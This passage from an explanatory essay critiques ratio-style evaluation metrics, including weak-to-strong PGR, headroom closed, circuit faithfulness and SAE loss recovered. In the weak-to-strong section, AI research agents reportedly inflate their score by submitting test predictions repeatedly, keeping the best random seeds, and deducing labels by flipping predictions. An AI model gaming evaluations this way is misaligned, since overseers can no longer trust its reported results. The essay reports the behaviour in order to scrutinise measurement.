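This choice affects which method ranks first. Mallen and colleagues' best method has an overall PGR of 0.75, but the plain average of its eleven dataset PGRs would be only 0.27. Another method, with an overall PGR of 0.69, would rank first with a plain average of 0.88, because its PGR on the authors dataset is 5.38. Averaging first doesn't make the PGR for that dataset more useful, because even after Mallen and colleagues averaged the AUROCs over models, there was almost no gap to divide by.

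### A PGR of 0.97 without the accuracies

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much higher PGR than earlier methods had reached on their task. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed training methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

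Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

Wen and colleagues do not state the accuracies behind these two figures. They say they chose models with a substantial performance gap and a weak model that did better than chance, so a tiny denominator is unlikely. Still, the gains in percentage points could vary widely depending on the gap. If the gap was 20 points, the researchers' best method gained 4.6 points over the weak model and the agents' method gained 19.4. If it was five points, the gains were about 1.2 and 4.9, and the agents' lead was 3.7 points.

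PGR shows that the agents' method worked almost as well as training on correct labels, which the student's accuracy alone would not show. But it doesn't show how reliable the student is, because a student can recover 97% of the gap and still make many mistakes if the ceiling is low. A reader would need the raw scores to judge reliability, and the number of test questions to judge how precisely Wen and colleagues had measured the difference.

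The 0.97 may also be too high because the agents could submit test-set predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others worked out correct labels by changing one prediction and checking whether PGR went up. On a test of 1,000 questions with a gap of 20 points, one answer changes PGR by 0.005, which is easy to detect. Limiting submissions prevented these tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours.

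Burns and colleagues had measured the effect of a milder form of this. On their language tasks, using the correct test labels to decide when to stop training raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with the model at the end of training.

The results on other datasets are harder to explain by repeated testing. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' ideas to checking mathematical solutions and computer code. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. The agents' best idea worked on both datasets. The second worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the strong model's predictions before fine-tuning were much weaker.

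A trial with Anthropic's production training system was less successful. It used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and an idea that had reached a PGR of 0.78 with the small models. The best version improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues give no floor or ceiling for this trial, so the result can't be compared directly with 0.78 or 0.97. A gain of 0.5 points would be a PGR of 0.50 if the production gap was one point and 0.025 if it was 20 points, but in both cases the gain would be indistinguishable from zero. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's existing knowledge, because they tried only one simple way of getting it to judge which reply was better.

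### Using a perfect score as the ceiling

In August 2026, a follow-up study replaced the trained ceiling with a perfect score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each benchmark they calculate the "safety headroom closed":

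headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The headroom is the gap between the untrained target model's score and a perfect score of 1. If each answer either passes or fails, the share of headroom closed is the share of the original failures that training removes. The result for each behaviour combines three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies the values together and takes a root. The best methods closed a share of the headroom ranging from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which is exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

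The denominator here, 1 minus the baseline, is less noisy than PGR's because a perfect score has no sampling error, but it can still be very small. On a 200-question benchmark, a baseline of 0.98 means four failures. Fixing two of them closes 50% of the headroom, and one extra failure gives −25%. With a baseline of 0.50, fixing two failures closes only 2%.

A perfect score may also be out of reach. If 2% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores 0.98. A model that starts at 0.90 can then close at most 80% of the headroom, and one that starts at 0.97 can close at most a third.

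Chen and colleagues avoid the worst cases by using a benchmark only if the baseline is between 0.05 and 0.9 and there are at least 25 independently graded samples. The rule is sensible but still allows a good deal of noise. Their benchmarks average about 200 examples. With that many pass-or-fail examples and a baseline of 0.9, the baseline's standard error is about two points, or a fifth of the headroom. At the minimum of 25 samples, with 22 passes, a single answer is a third of the headroom.

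In two further experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues measured the behaviours with Petri, an automated audit that rates conversations from 1 (safest) to 10. They also changed how they combined the results, since a geometric mean is zero if any behaviour fails to improve. They argued that this was likely because most of the ten behaviours were already close to the safe end before training. The scores they report don't support that explanation, as the two untrained models averaged 6.20 and 6.54. Even if four behaviours scored 10, the other six would have to average about 3.7 to produce a mean of 6.20.

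The new formula takes the geometric mean over only the behaviours that improved and multiplies it by the share that improved. One unchanged behaviour no longer reduces the total to zero, but the formula still misleads when the baseline is nearly perfect. If the best possible score is 1, an improvement from 1.2 to 1.1 closes half of the headroom, as does an improvement from 7 to 4.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether closing more headroom on the benchmarks led to safer behaviour in the audit. For deception, the untrained small model had an audit score of 7.5. A method that had closed a very small but positive share of the headroom scored 8.1, significantly worse than the untrained model. The winning method scored 5.7 and a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, a difference within the margin of error, so the extra headroom the winner closed brought no measurable improvement.

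The choice of ceiling changes the result of their last experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, and the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. If the released version were the ceiling, the result would be about 90% (65/72), assuming that both models improved on all ten behaviours. We can see from the 65% that a good deal of bad behaviour remained, and from the 90% that the new training data did nearly as well as Anthropic's full alignment training.

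## Extreme scores in circuit faithfulness

Interpretability researchers use a gap-closed score called faithfulness to judge how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour on a task. The floor and ceiling are the full model's outputs on two slightly different prompts, and a perfect score is 1. If the two outputs are nearly the same, the score can reach 20 or more even when the circuit's output is close to the full model's.

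### How researchers test a circuit

A transformer's main components are its attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and its MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Every component passes its output to all later components, and researchers treat these connections as the edges of a graph. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that circuit researchers often study, has 32,491 edges. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that keep only 1% or 2% of these edges.

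One of their tasks is subject-verb agreement. The clean input is "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for a plural verb, and the corrupted input is "The key on the cabinet". The output measure is the total probability of plural verbs minus the total probability of singular verbs. The test has three steps:

1. The researcher runs the full model on the corrupted input, saves its activations and records the output measure, b′.
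2. The researcher runs the full model on the clean input and records b.
3. The researcher runs the model on the clean input again, but makes every edge outside the circuit carry its saved corrupted activation. The output measure is now m.

In the third run, the information that there are several keys can reach the output only through the circuit. Normalised faithfulness is

(m − b′) / (b − b′)

The numerator of the faithfulness score is the change in the circuit's output from the corrupted to the clean input. The denominator is the change in the full model's output, or the model's response for short. A circuit with every edge would score 1, and a circuit with no edges would score 0.

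*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) defines unfaithfulness as the distance of this score from 1. It simplifies to |b − m| / |b − b′|, the circuit's error divided by the size of the full model's response. Here are two prompts with invented numbers.

| | Strong-response prompt | Weak-response prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, clean input (b) | 0.40 | 0.012 |
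| Full model, corrupted input (b′) | −0.40 | 0.008 |
| Circuit, clean input (m) | 0.32 | 0.092 |
| Full model's response | 0.80 | 0.004 |
| Circuit's miss | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Faithfulness | 0.9 | 21 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.1 | 20 |

The circuit misses the full model's output by 0.08 on both prompts, but its unfaithfulness is 200 times as high on the weak-response prompt.

The score of 21 is extreme because the circuit only approximates the model, and its error doesn't shrink in proportion to the response. Sampling error doesn't contribute, because a model gives the same output whenever it processes the same prompt, apart from tiny rounding differences. Repeating the measurement would again give a response of 0.004 and a score of 21.

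### One prompt with scores of 0.267, 20 and 80

Wu and colleagues found scores like this in GPT-2 small. In their main example, each prompt consists of "The", a plural noun, "from" and another plural noun, and the corrupted version makes the first noun singular. They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, with about 826 edges (2.5% of the model). Most of these circuits had low unfaithfulness, but the one for prompt 78 scored about 20.

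Researchers usually choose a circuit by averaging the importance of each edge over many prompts, so a prompt might score badly only because the resulting circuit doesn't suit it. That doesn't explain prompt 78's poor score, which came from a circuit found in a separate search for that prompt.

Its score also changed erratically with the size of the circuit. The unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges, about 0.1% of the model, but rose to around 80 with a larger circuit. Wu and colleagues think that adding edges generally brings a circuit closer to the full model, but not necessarily on every prompt. A very small circuit can behave quite differently from the model and still give nearly the same output on one input by coincidence.

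An unfaithfulness of 80 is possible only with a very small denominator. The output measure is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and a circuit's output can differ from the full model's by at most 2. The denominator, which is the full model's response on prompt 78, must therefore be no more than about 0.025.

Wu and colleagues define a pessimistic unfaithfulness, the worst value among the circuits they tested at a given size or larger, so that a small circuit doesn't score well by coincidence. By this measure, prompt 78 scores around 80 at 31 edges instead of 0.267. The curve now never rises as the circuit grows, but a small circuit can score badly only because a larger one did.

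They then compared prompts by rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. Prompts with a smaller response tended to have a higher pessimistic unfaithfulness. This alone is weak evidence that the circuits are fine, because dividing by a small response raises the score. A more informative test is the rank correlation between the miss itself, without the division, and the size of the response. This was positive, so the circuits tended to miss by less on prompts with a smaller response. The worst scores generally did not come from the prompts where the circuit's output was furthest from the model's.

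The two correlations suggest that the miss grows with the response, but less than proportionally. For example, if the miss is 0.02 plus 5% of the response, a response of 0.80 gives a miss of 0.06 and an unfaithfulness of 0.075. A response of 0.004 gives a smaller miss, 0.0202, but an unfaithfulness of about 5. The constant term dominates the ratio when the denominator is small, as it did for the agent that needed 30 seconds to start up.

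Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on two models, three tasks and a range of circuit sizes, and the trends mostly held. Many of the correlations were not significant, particularly for sentence templates on which the circuits already did well and left little variation to explain. The task of completing a range of years was a partial exception, because the miss first rose with the response and then fell. They therefore left out prompts beyond the first 70% of each template's range of responses. This makes the positive correlation less general than it looks, but it doesn't affect the conclusion about weak responses, because they kept all the prompts with weak responses.

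### Why weak responses are harder to reproduce

A small denominator is only one reason for the poor scores. Wu and colleagues also found that a circuit of a given size captures a smaller share of the model's activity when the response is weak.

They score each edge by its conductance, which measures how much the edge contributes to the output as the input moves from corrupted to clean. The most important edges contributed much more on prompts with strong responses than on prompts with weak ones, while the minor edges contributed only a little more. They call this selective contribution scaling.

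Suppose a circuit keeps ten major edges and leaves out 100 minor ones, and that the contributions simply add up:

| | Stronger response | Weaker response |
|---|---|---|
| Ten major edges | 10 × 0.07 = 0.70 | 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 |
| 100 minor edges | 100 × 0.001 = 0.10 | 100 × 0.0008 = 0.08 |
| Full response | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Share that the circuit captures | 88% | 38% |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.12 | 0.62 |

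The miss falls from 0.10 to 0.08, but the unfaithfulness rises fivefold. Part of that rise reflects the model's actual behaviour, because minor edges produce most of the response when it is weak. An evaluator who dismissed every poor score as an artefact of division would overlook this.

An unfaithfulness score above 1 requires edges that work against each other, or effects that don't simply add up, so leaving out minor edges can't explain a score of 20 by itself. If every edge pushed the output in the same direction and their effects added up, a circuit could lose at most the whole response, and its unfaithfulness would be at most 1. On the invented weak-response prompt, for example, the circuit's edges might contribute 0.084 and the omitted edges −0.080, leaving the full model with a response of 0.004.

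Wu and colleagues conclude that the variation between prompts is "largely benign". That is reasonable if the goal is to reproduce the model's output to within a few hundredths, but less reassuring for a researcher who wants to know why the model's output barely favours either answer on a particular prompt. In the example, the circuit mildly favours plural verbs where the full model shows almost no preference for them, because the circuit leaves out the edges that cancel this preference.

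In another test, Wu and colleagues applied a circuit they had found on one agreement prompt to a prompt with a different structure. On the new prompt, the full model scored the right verb form 0.12 above the wrong one, but the circuit scored it 0.22 below. The circuit therefore missed the full model's result by 0.34, which is clearly a bad failure even without computing a ratio.

Wu and colleagues advise against using faithfulness to decide which of two prompts has the better circuit. They still consider it useful for tracking how a circuit improves as researchers allow it more edges, especially over many prompts, where a coincidence on a single prompt has less influence.

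### How the ablation changes the floor

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) had already reported extreme scores on single prompts. It also showed that a given circuit's score depends heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the model.

Miller and colleagues' main case is a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". The score is the circuit's logit difference between the two names as a percentage of the full model's. It doesn't subtract the logit difference from a corrupted run, so its floor is always zero. Wang and colleagues, who identified the circuit by hand, had reported a score of 87% when they replaced the components outside the circuit with their average activations over sentences with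 three different names. Miller and colleagues varied this procedure.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablating single edges instead of whole components | Substantially higher, with a median well over 100% in one version |
| Using activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablating at every position in the text, not only those outside the circuit | Lower |
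| Averaging the replacement activations over more sentences | Higher |

The score was also higher for sentences that mention the repeated name first, as in the example with John and Mary. Miller and colleagues point out that if another version of the test had given Wang's group a score above 100% or below 0%, the group would have trusted the circuit much less and might have chosen different edges.

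The ablation matters partly because it determines the model's performance with an empty circuit, which is the natural floor. Miller and colleagues asked the model Pythia-2.8B which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced all the model's activations with averages, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, its accuracy was 0%, because those activations pointed to the wrong answer. Suppose the full model is always right and a circuit is right 60% of the time. The gap-closed score is 0.60 with a floor of zero but only 0.40 with a floor of one third. In practice, the circuit's own accuracy would also change with the ablation.

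No floor is correct for every purpose. Replacing activations with their averages preserves whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Replacing them with zeros removes that too, so a circuit must also compute that a name is needed. Miller and colleagues therefore argue that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. They showed this with a tiny transformer built to run a known program, in which one edge carried only information about word positions. The model needs this edge under zero ablation but not when the replacement activations come from another input, because the positions are the same there. Three automatic search methods seemed to make mistakes when researchers compared their circuits with the zero-ablation answer, but all three perfectly matched the answer for the kind of ablation they used.

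The order of averaging also affected the score. Wang's group averaged the logit differences over all prompts before dividing. Miller and colleagues divided for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, and got a substantially higher result. A few individual prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. If the full model's logit difference on a prompt was 0.01, a circuit with a logit difference of 2 would score 20,000%. One such prompt among 100 would add 200 percentage points to the average.

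Miller and colleagues found this spread concerning and suggested that the circuit partly balances very high scores against very low ones. Given Wu and colleagues' results, small denominators are a likely cause of the most extreme values. This doesn't fully answer the concern, because scores for the middle half of the prompts also spanned up to 50 percentage points. A handful of tiny denominators can't have produced that range, since it excludes the highest and lowest quarters of the scores.

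### What the repairs lose

Researchers have tried several ways to keep weak-response prompts from dominating. The table applies them to the two invented prompts from the start of this section.

| Method | Strong-response prompt | Weak-response prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised faithfulness | 0.9 | 21 |
| Pooling the two prompts | 1.0 for both together | 1.0 for both together |
| Normalised Deviation Faithfulness | 0.9 | 0 |
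| Absolute denominator with a guard against zero | 0.9 | 21 |
| Excluding denominators below one millionth | 0.9 | 21 |

Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the circuit's changes over all prompts, adding up the full model's responses, and dividing the first total by the second. Their first reason is that the usual search methods already average each edge's importance over prompts, so a pooled score measures what those methods try to reproduce. Their second is that pooling gives little weight to prompts with weak responses, whose poor scores they consider mostly artefacts. If 99 prompts did well, with an unfaithfulness of 0.1, and one had an unfaithfulness of 80, the plain average of the per-prompt scores would be 0.90.

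The drawback of pooling is that misses in opposite directions cancel. On the two invented prompts, the circuit's changes are 0.72 and 0.084, and the model's responses are 0.80 and 0.004. Each set sums to 0.804, so the pooled faithfulness is a perfect 1.0 even though the circuit missed by 0.08 on each prompt. Adding up the sizes of the misses instead would give an unfaithfulness of 0.16/0.804, or about 0.20.

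Pooling can also hide a circuit's failure on a whole group of prompts. Suppose a circuit recovers all of a 0.80 response on each of 90 prompts and none of a 0.10 response on each of ten others. Its pooled faithfulness is 72/73, or 0.99. This could well happen, because Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for sentences with different structures. On the agreement task, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges.

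**Circuit-model distance.** *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores the methods that search for circuits instead of single circuits. It measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and summarises the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio is roughly the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. If C(k) is the circuit with a share k of the model's edges, the distance is

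∫₀¹ |1 − faithfulness of C(k)| dk

A search method with faithfulness scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 at three equally spaced circuit sizes would average 0.9, the same as a method that scores 0.9 at every size. The average distance from 1 would be 0.3 for the first method and 0.1 for the second. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using the average, called the performance ratio, to find the parts that help a model do a task well, and the distance to explain everything the model does, including undesirable behaviour.

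The distance prevents a shortfall at one circuit size from cancelling an overshoot at another. However, it uses the circuit's overall performance on the dataset, so at each size, shortfalls on some prompts can still cancel overshoots on others. It also combines all sizes into one number, and circuits with up to 2% of the edges, the ones people can hope to interpret, make up only a fiftieth of the range of sizes in the formula.

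**Normalised Deviation Faithfulness.** Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, needed a score for single prompts because they wanted to explain how a model answers a particular question. They adapted the circuit-model distance to

1 − min(|b − m| / |b − b′|, 1)

This score lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for an overshoot as for an equally large shortfall. The test used multiple-choice marketing questions and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The corrupted input kept the four options but replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The output measure was the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

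| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, real question (b) | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| Full model, question replaced (b′) | −0.16 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Circuit, real question (m) | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Normalised faithfulness | 2.15 | 1.32 | −1.57 |
| Normalised Deviation Faithfulness | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

On question 2, the model did better without the question than with it, so the denominator is negative. Normalised faithfulness is still positive because the circuit's output also fell, by somewhat more than the model's. The new score of 0.68 credits the circuit with reproducing most of the model's behaviour but doesn't show that it overshot, because a normalised faithfulness of 0.68 would have produced the same score.

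Clipping gives questions 1 and 3 the same score of 0, although the circuit missed by 0.14 on question 1 and by 1.09 on question 3. The small denominator still makes the score misleading, but the score is now 0 instead of 21. Clipping improves averages, since one prompt among 100 can move the result by at most 0.01, but a dataset with many weak responses will score poorly even if the circuits miss by only a little.

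Clipping also raises the score of circuits that do nothing useful, just as setting below-chance results to zero gives guessing a positive average. Wu and Barez found that random circuits averaged about 0.1 to 0.2 on general multiple-choice questions. Their best method averaged about 0.6 with 1.3% of the model's edges. The right baseline for that score is 0.2 rather than 0. The method picks the best of ten circuits for each question, which would inflate any noisy score. But the best of ten random circuits of that size scored only about 0.2 on astronomy questions, so selection alone doesn't explain the result.

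As further support, Wu and Barez switched off gender-related features in their circuits' components. This reduced the model's gender bias by 0.81 logits with the highest-scoring circuit for each prompt, and by 0.23 with the lowest-scoring one. The new score evidently tracks something useful. But they chose prompts on which the model was strongly biased, so the denominators were probably large, and the experiment doesn't test the score on weak responses.

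They also report that normalised faithfulness fluctuated widely on 152 astronomy questions, even after averaging. They computed the ratio separately for each question, so this result isn't evidence against pooling. Pooling might not have worked well there either, because responses with opposite signs can cancel. For example, the responses to questions 1 and 2 in the table are 0.12 and −0.22, which sum to −0.10, closer to zero than either.

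**Absolute values and guards against zero.** The Mamba study takes the absolute value of the denominator, which gives the untouched model a score of −1 on prompts with a negative response. It also adds a guard that prevents a division error when the response is exactly zero, but this doesn't affect the weak-response prompt, whose response of 0.004 still produces a score of 21.

**Excluding tiny denominators.** An evaluator can also drop every prompt whose denominator is below one millionth, but this still allows extreme scores. A miss of 0.08 divided by a response of 0.00001, which is ten times the cutoff, gives an unfaithfulness of 8,000. The cutoff may also let rounding errors through. Logits stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers have a spacing of about 0.000008 between 64 and 128, so a difference between two logits in that range can be pure rounding error and still exceed the cutoff.

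A useful threshold depends on how far circuits typically miss. If misses of 0.08 are common, the evaluator would have to exclude every response below 0.08 to keep those misses from producing an unfaithfulness above 1. Hanna and colleagues used a similar cut-off, dropping prompts on which GPT-2 small's output favoured the right answer by less than 0.1. However, they applied it to the clean output b, not the response. A prompt with a clean output of 0.30 and a corrupted output of 0.29 would pass, even though its response, the denominator, would be only 0.01.

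## Large denominators that hide differences in sparse autoencoder scores

A large denominator makes a ratio stable, but it can squeeze very different results into a narrow range of scores. This often happens with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers use to break a model's activations into interpretable pieces. A common SAE score compares the damage an SAE does to a model with the damage from setting the same activations to zero. Zeroing them can do so much damage that even a poor SAE scores above 90%.

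### What a sparse autoencoder does

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so studying neurons one at a time reveals little. One proposed explanation is that the model represents far more concepts than a layer has neurons. Each concept would have its own direction in the space of activations, and only a few concepts would be active on any one input.

An SAE tries to find these directions. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write its approximation of an activation x as

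x ≈ x₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Each d is the direction of a learned feature, the matching f is how strongly that feature is active, and x₀ is a constant. An encoder calculates the f values from x, and a decoder adds up the terms to produce the reconstruction. There are many more features than numbers in x, but nearly all the f values should be zero on any input. L0 is the average number of active features per input.

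The usual training method penalises both the squared error of the reconstruction and the total strength of the active features. Allowing more active features generally improves the reconstruction but makes it harder to interpret, so a fair comparison needs SAEs with a similar number of active features (L0). The penalty on feature strength also makes an SAE underestimate how strongly its features are active. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' gated SAE reduces this bias by computing which features are active separately from how strong they are.

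A reconstruction with a small squared error can still lose details that the model needs. To test for this, researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure the model's loss on ordinary text.

### Loss recovered

Loss recovered puts the result of this test on a scale from the ablated model to the intact one:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − intact loss) / (zero-ablation loss − intact loss)

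The score is one minus a fraction whose numerator is the damage done by the SAE and whose denominator is the damage done by zero ablation. An SAE that always outputs zeros therefore scores 0%, and a perfect reconstruction scores 100%.

A commenter on an online forum gave an example of how this can mislead. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2 nats, the model with the SAE has a loss of 3, and zero ablation raises the loss to 13. The score is 1 − 1/11, or 91%. But an extra nat is a lot of damage, because it cuts the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the right next token from 13.5% to 5.0%.

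Differences between good SAEs look very small on this scale. An SAE with a loss of 2.2 scores 98.2%, and one with a loss of 2.4 scores 96.4%. The second increases the model's loss twice as much as the first, but its score is only 1.8 points lower.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues' results show the same effect. They trained ordinary and gated SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-7B, which has a loss of 2.54 nats when intact. For two SAEs with about 28 active features each, the loss was 3.03 with the ordinary SAE and 2.79 with the gated one. The gated SAE roughly halved the added loss, from 0.49 to 0.25 nats, but loss recovered rose only from 97.2% to 98.5%, which makes the improvement look smaller than it was.

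These SAEs were trained on the residual stream, the running total that carries information from each layer to the next. Setting it to zero erases everything the model has computed up to that point. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, this raises the loss to 30.4 nats. Guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 256,000 tokens would produce a loss of only ln 256,000, or about 12.5 nats. An SAE at this layer that reduced the model to uniform guessing would therefore recover 64% of the loss.

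### The objection to zero ablation

In a 2024 forum post about the gated SAE paper, a commenter questioned the use of zero ablation, having found that it completely destroyed the model's performance. The commenter guessed that GPT-2 would recover about 90% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, despite having only a tiny fraction of its capabilities. The arithmetic makes this guess plausible. If the zero-ablated model has a loss of 13 and the original model has a loss of 2, any model with a loss of 3.1 scores 90%.

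The gated SAE researchers largely agreed. They said they had used zero ablation mainly for continuity with earlier work at Anthropic, and because it was a little easier to explain than mean ablation, which requires choosing data to average over. They also argued that the choice didn't affect their main result, because they were comparing gated and ordinary SAEs at the same place in the same model.

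That argument is correct. At a fixed site, the intact loss and the zero-ablation loss are constants, and the formula simplifies to

loss recovered = (zero-ablation loss − loss with SAE) / (zero-ablation loss − intact loss)

The score is a constant minus a fixed multiple of the loss with the SAE. In the example above, it is 13/11 minus one eleventh of the loss. A lower loss therefore always gives a higher score, and equal differences in loss produce equal differences in score. Replacing zero ablation with mean ablation would change the constants but not the ranking, provided that mean ablation also raises the loss.

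Readers can also calculate how much loss an SAE adds by multiplying its score's shortfall from 100% by the denominator. If an SAE scores 96.4% and zero ablation adds 11 nats, the SAE adds 0.036 × 11, or about 0.4 nats. Readers can get the denominator from the revised version of the gated SAE paper, which lists the intact, SAE and zero-ablation losses for each SAE in its tables.

### Comparing different sites

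The ranking is no longer reliable when the SAEs come from different sites, because the denominator changes. The four examples below are all gated SAEs from the tables in the gated SAE paper. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller open model.

| Site | Active features | Damage from SAE (nats) | Damage from zero ablation (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, layer 13, residual stream | 13.1 | 0.209 | 27.816 | 99.3% |
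| Gemma-7B, layer 13, MLP output | 36.0 | 0.011 | 0.045 | 76.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 16, MLP output | 51.0 | 0.0079 | 0.0400 | 80.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 20, MLP output | 51.0 | 0.0076 | 0.1324 | 94.3% |

On Gemma-7B, the residual-stream SAE does about 20 times as much damage as the MLP SAE but scores 23 points higher. An MLP block's output is only one of many contributions to the residual stream, so zero-ablating it does much less damage than zero-ablating the stream itself. The two Pythia SAEs have the same number of active features and do almost the same damage, but their scores differ by 14 points because zero ablation does over three times as much damage at layer 20 as at layer 16.

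The damage alone doesn't settle which SAE is better, however, because every SAE looks harmless at a site that contributes little to the model's predictions. Removing the MLP output at layer 13 of Gemma-7B would raise the loss by only 0.045 nats, so an SAE there could lose everything and still do less damage than a good residual-stream SAE. The score of 76% correctly shows that this SAE loses about a quarter of the MLP block's contribution to lowering the loss. Loss recovered is useful for judging how much of one site's contribution survives, and the damage for judging how much worse the whole model has become.

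Loss recovered can also have a very small denominator. Zero ablation of the attention output at layer 13 of Gemma-7B adds only 0.014 nats to the model's loss, so a change of 0.001 nats in the SAE's loss moves the score by seven points. The same change would move the score by 0.004 points in the residual stream at that layer.

### When the floor or ceiling is wrong

Zero ablation also gives an SAE credit for reproducing the average activation, which takes no information about the particular input. One of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' ordinary SAEs, trained on the MLP output at layer 6 of Gemma-7B, had an average of 0.2 active features per token. On at least 80% of tokens it had no active features and output just its constant, x₀, yet it still recovered 42% of the loss. Much of that score probably comes from the constant, whose contribution would largely disappear if mean ablation were the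 floor.

At another site, the intact model's loss is the wrong standard for a perfect score. On the attention output at layer 27 of Gemma-7B, one SAE with an L0 of 0.0 recovered 121% of the loss. The SAE ignored its input almost entirely, yet the model's loss was lower with the SAE's output than with the real activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the text they used differed from Gemma's original training data, and that replacing the activations at this site with their mean lowered the loss.

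Mean ablation wouldn't fix the score there, because the floor would be better than the ceiling and the ranking would reverse. The commenter's objection to zero ablation is good, but an evaluator who switches to mean ablation still has to check that it makes the model perform worse.

Reporting the share lost instead of the share recovered makes large differences easier to see. *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance*, a forum post, recommends plotting the "performance hit", which is the SAE's damage divided by the damage from mean ablation. Doubling the SAE's damage doubles the hit. With the zero-ablation denominator from the earlier example, the two SAEs' scores of 98.2% and 96.4% would become hits of 1.8% and 3.6%, which contain the same information but make it much easier to notice that one SAE does twice as much damage.

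A commenter on the post preferred the logarithm of the damage itself. On a logarithmic scale, doubling the damage is always a step of the same size, whatever the denominator. The post's author had been reluctant to take the logarithm of a loss that is already logarithmic, but the commenter replied that studies of how loss falls with model size and training do this routinely.

### Converting damage into training compute

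Another solution is to ask how much weaker the model has become. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed comparing the model that contains the SAE with an ordinary model trained with less computing power. The conversion has three steps:

1. The researcher uses a series of models to estimate how loss falls as training compute increases.
2. The researcher inserts the SAE into the model being studied and measures the loss.
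3. The researcher finds the amount of compute that would produce the same loss in an ordinary model, and divides it by the compute used to train the original.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. With this SAE inserted, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% as much compute. The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss with zero ablation as the floor. They gave that figure only in a footnote, because they considered zero ablation so harmful that even a very poor explanation of the model could score well.

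Suppose that each tenfold cut in training compute adds 0.2 nats to the loss. In the earlier example, the SAEs that scored 98.2% and 96.4% had losses of 2.2 and 2.4, which would match the losses of models trained with 10% and 1% of the original compute. The 1.8-point difference in loss recovered would then correspond to a tenfold difference in training compute.

The conversion is only as accurate as the estimated relation between compute and loss. If a tenfold cut in compute adds 0.25 nats instead of 0.2, an SAE that adds 0.2 nats leaves the model equivalent to one with 16% of the compute, and if the cut adds 0.15 nats, the figure is 5%. The relation is also unlikely to be a straight line over a wide range, so estimates for badly damaged models need particular care.

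In the discussion of the gated SAE paper, its authors objected that the conversion takes a lot of work, since it requires facts about smaller models that an evaluator can't get from the SAE alone. The commenter replied that smaller models take comparatively little compute and that many model families already include them. The authors also worried that results wouldn't be comparable between sites, because an attention SAE usually affects loss much less than a residual-stream SAE. One of them later withdrew this objection, since the compute figure could be rescaled for each site just as loss is. But rescaling would bring back a denominator that varies between sites, so the evaluator would again have to report it.

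In 2025 and 2026, evaluators increasingly treated loss as one test among several. A low loss shows that the SAE preserves what the model needs to predict text, but it doesn't show that people can understand the features or use them to control the model. Broader tests have problems too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, a widely used collection of SAE tests. Two of its metrics, which test whether researchers can use an SAE's features to make targeted changes, did so badly that Chanin advises against using them at their standard settings. The others varied more between repeated runs on the same SAE than researchers had assumed. Evaluators who add more metrics therefore still need to report the losses themselves.

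### Explained variance

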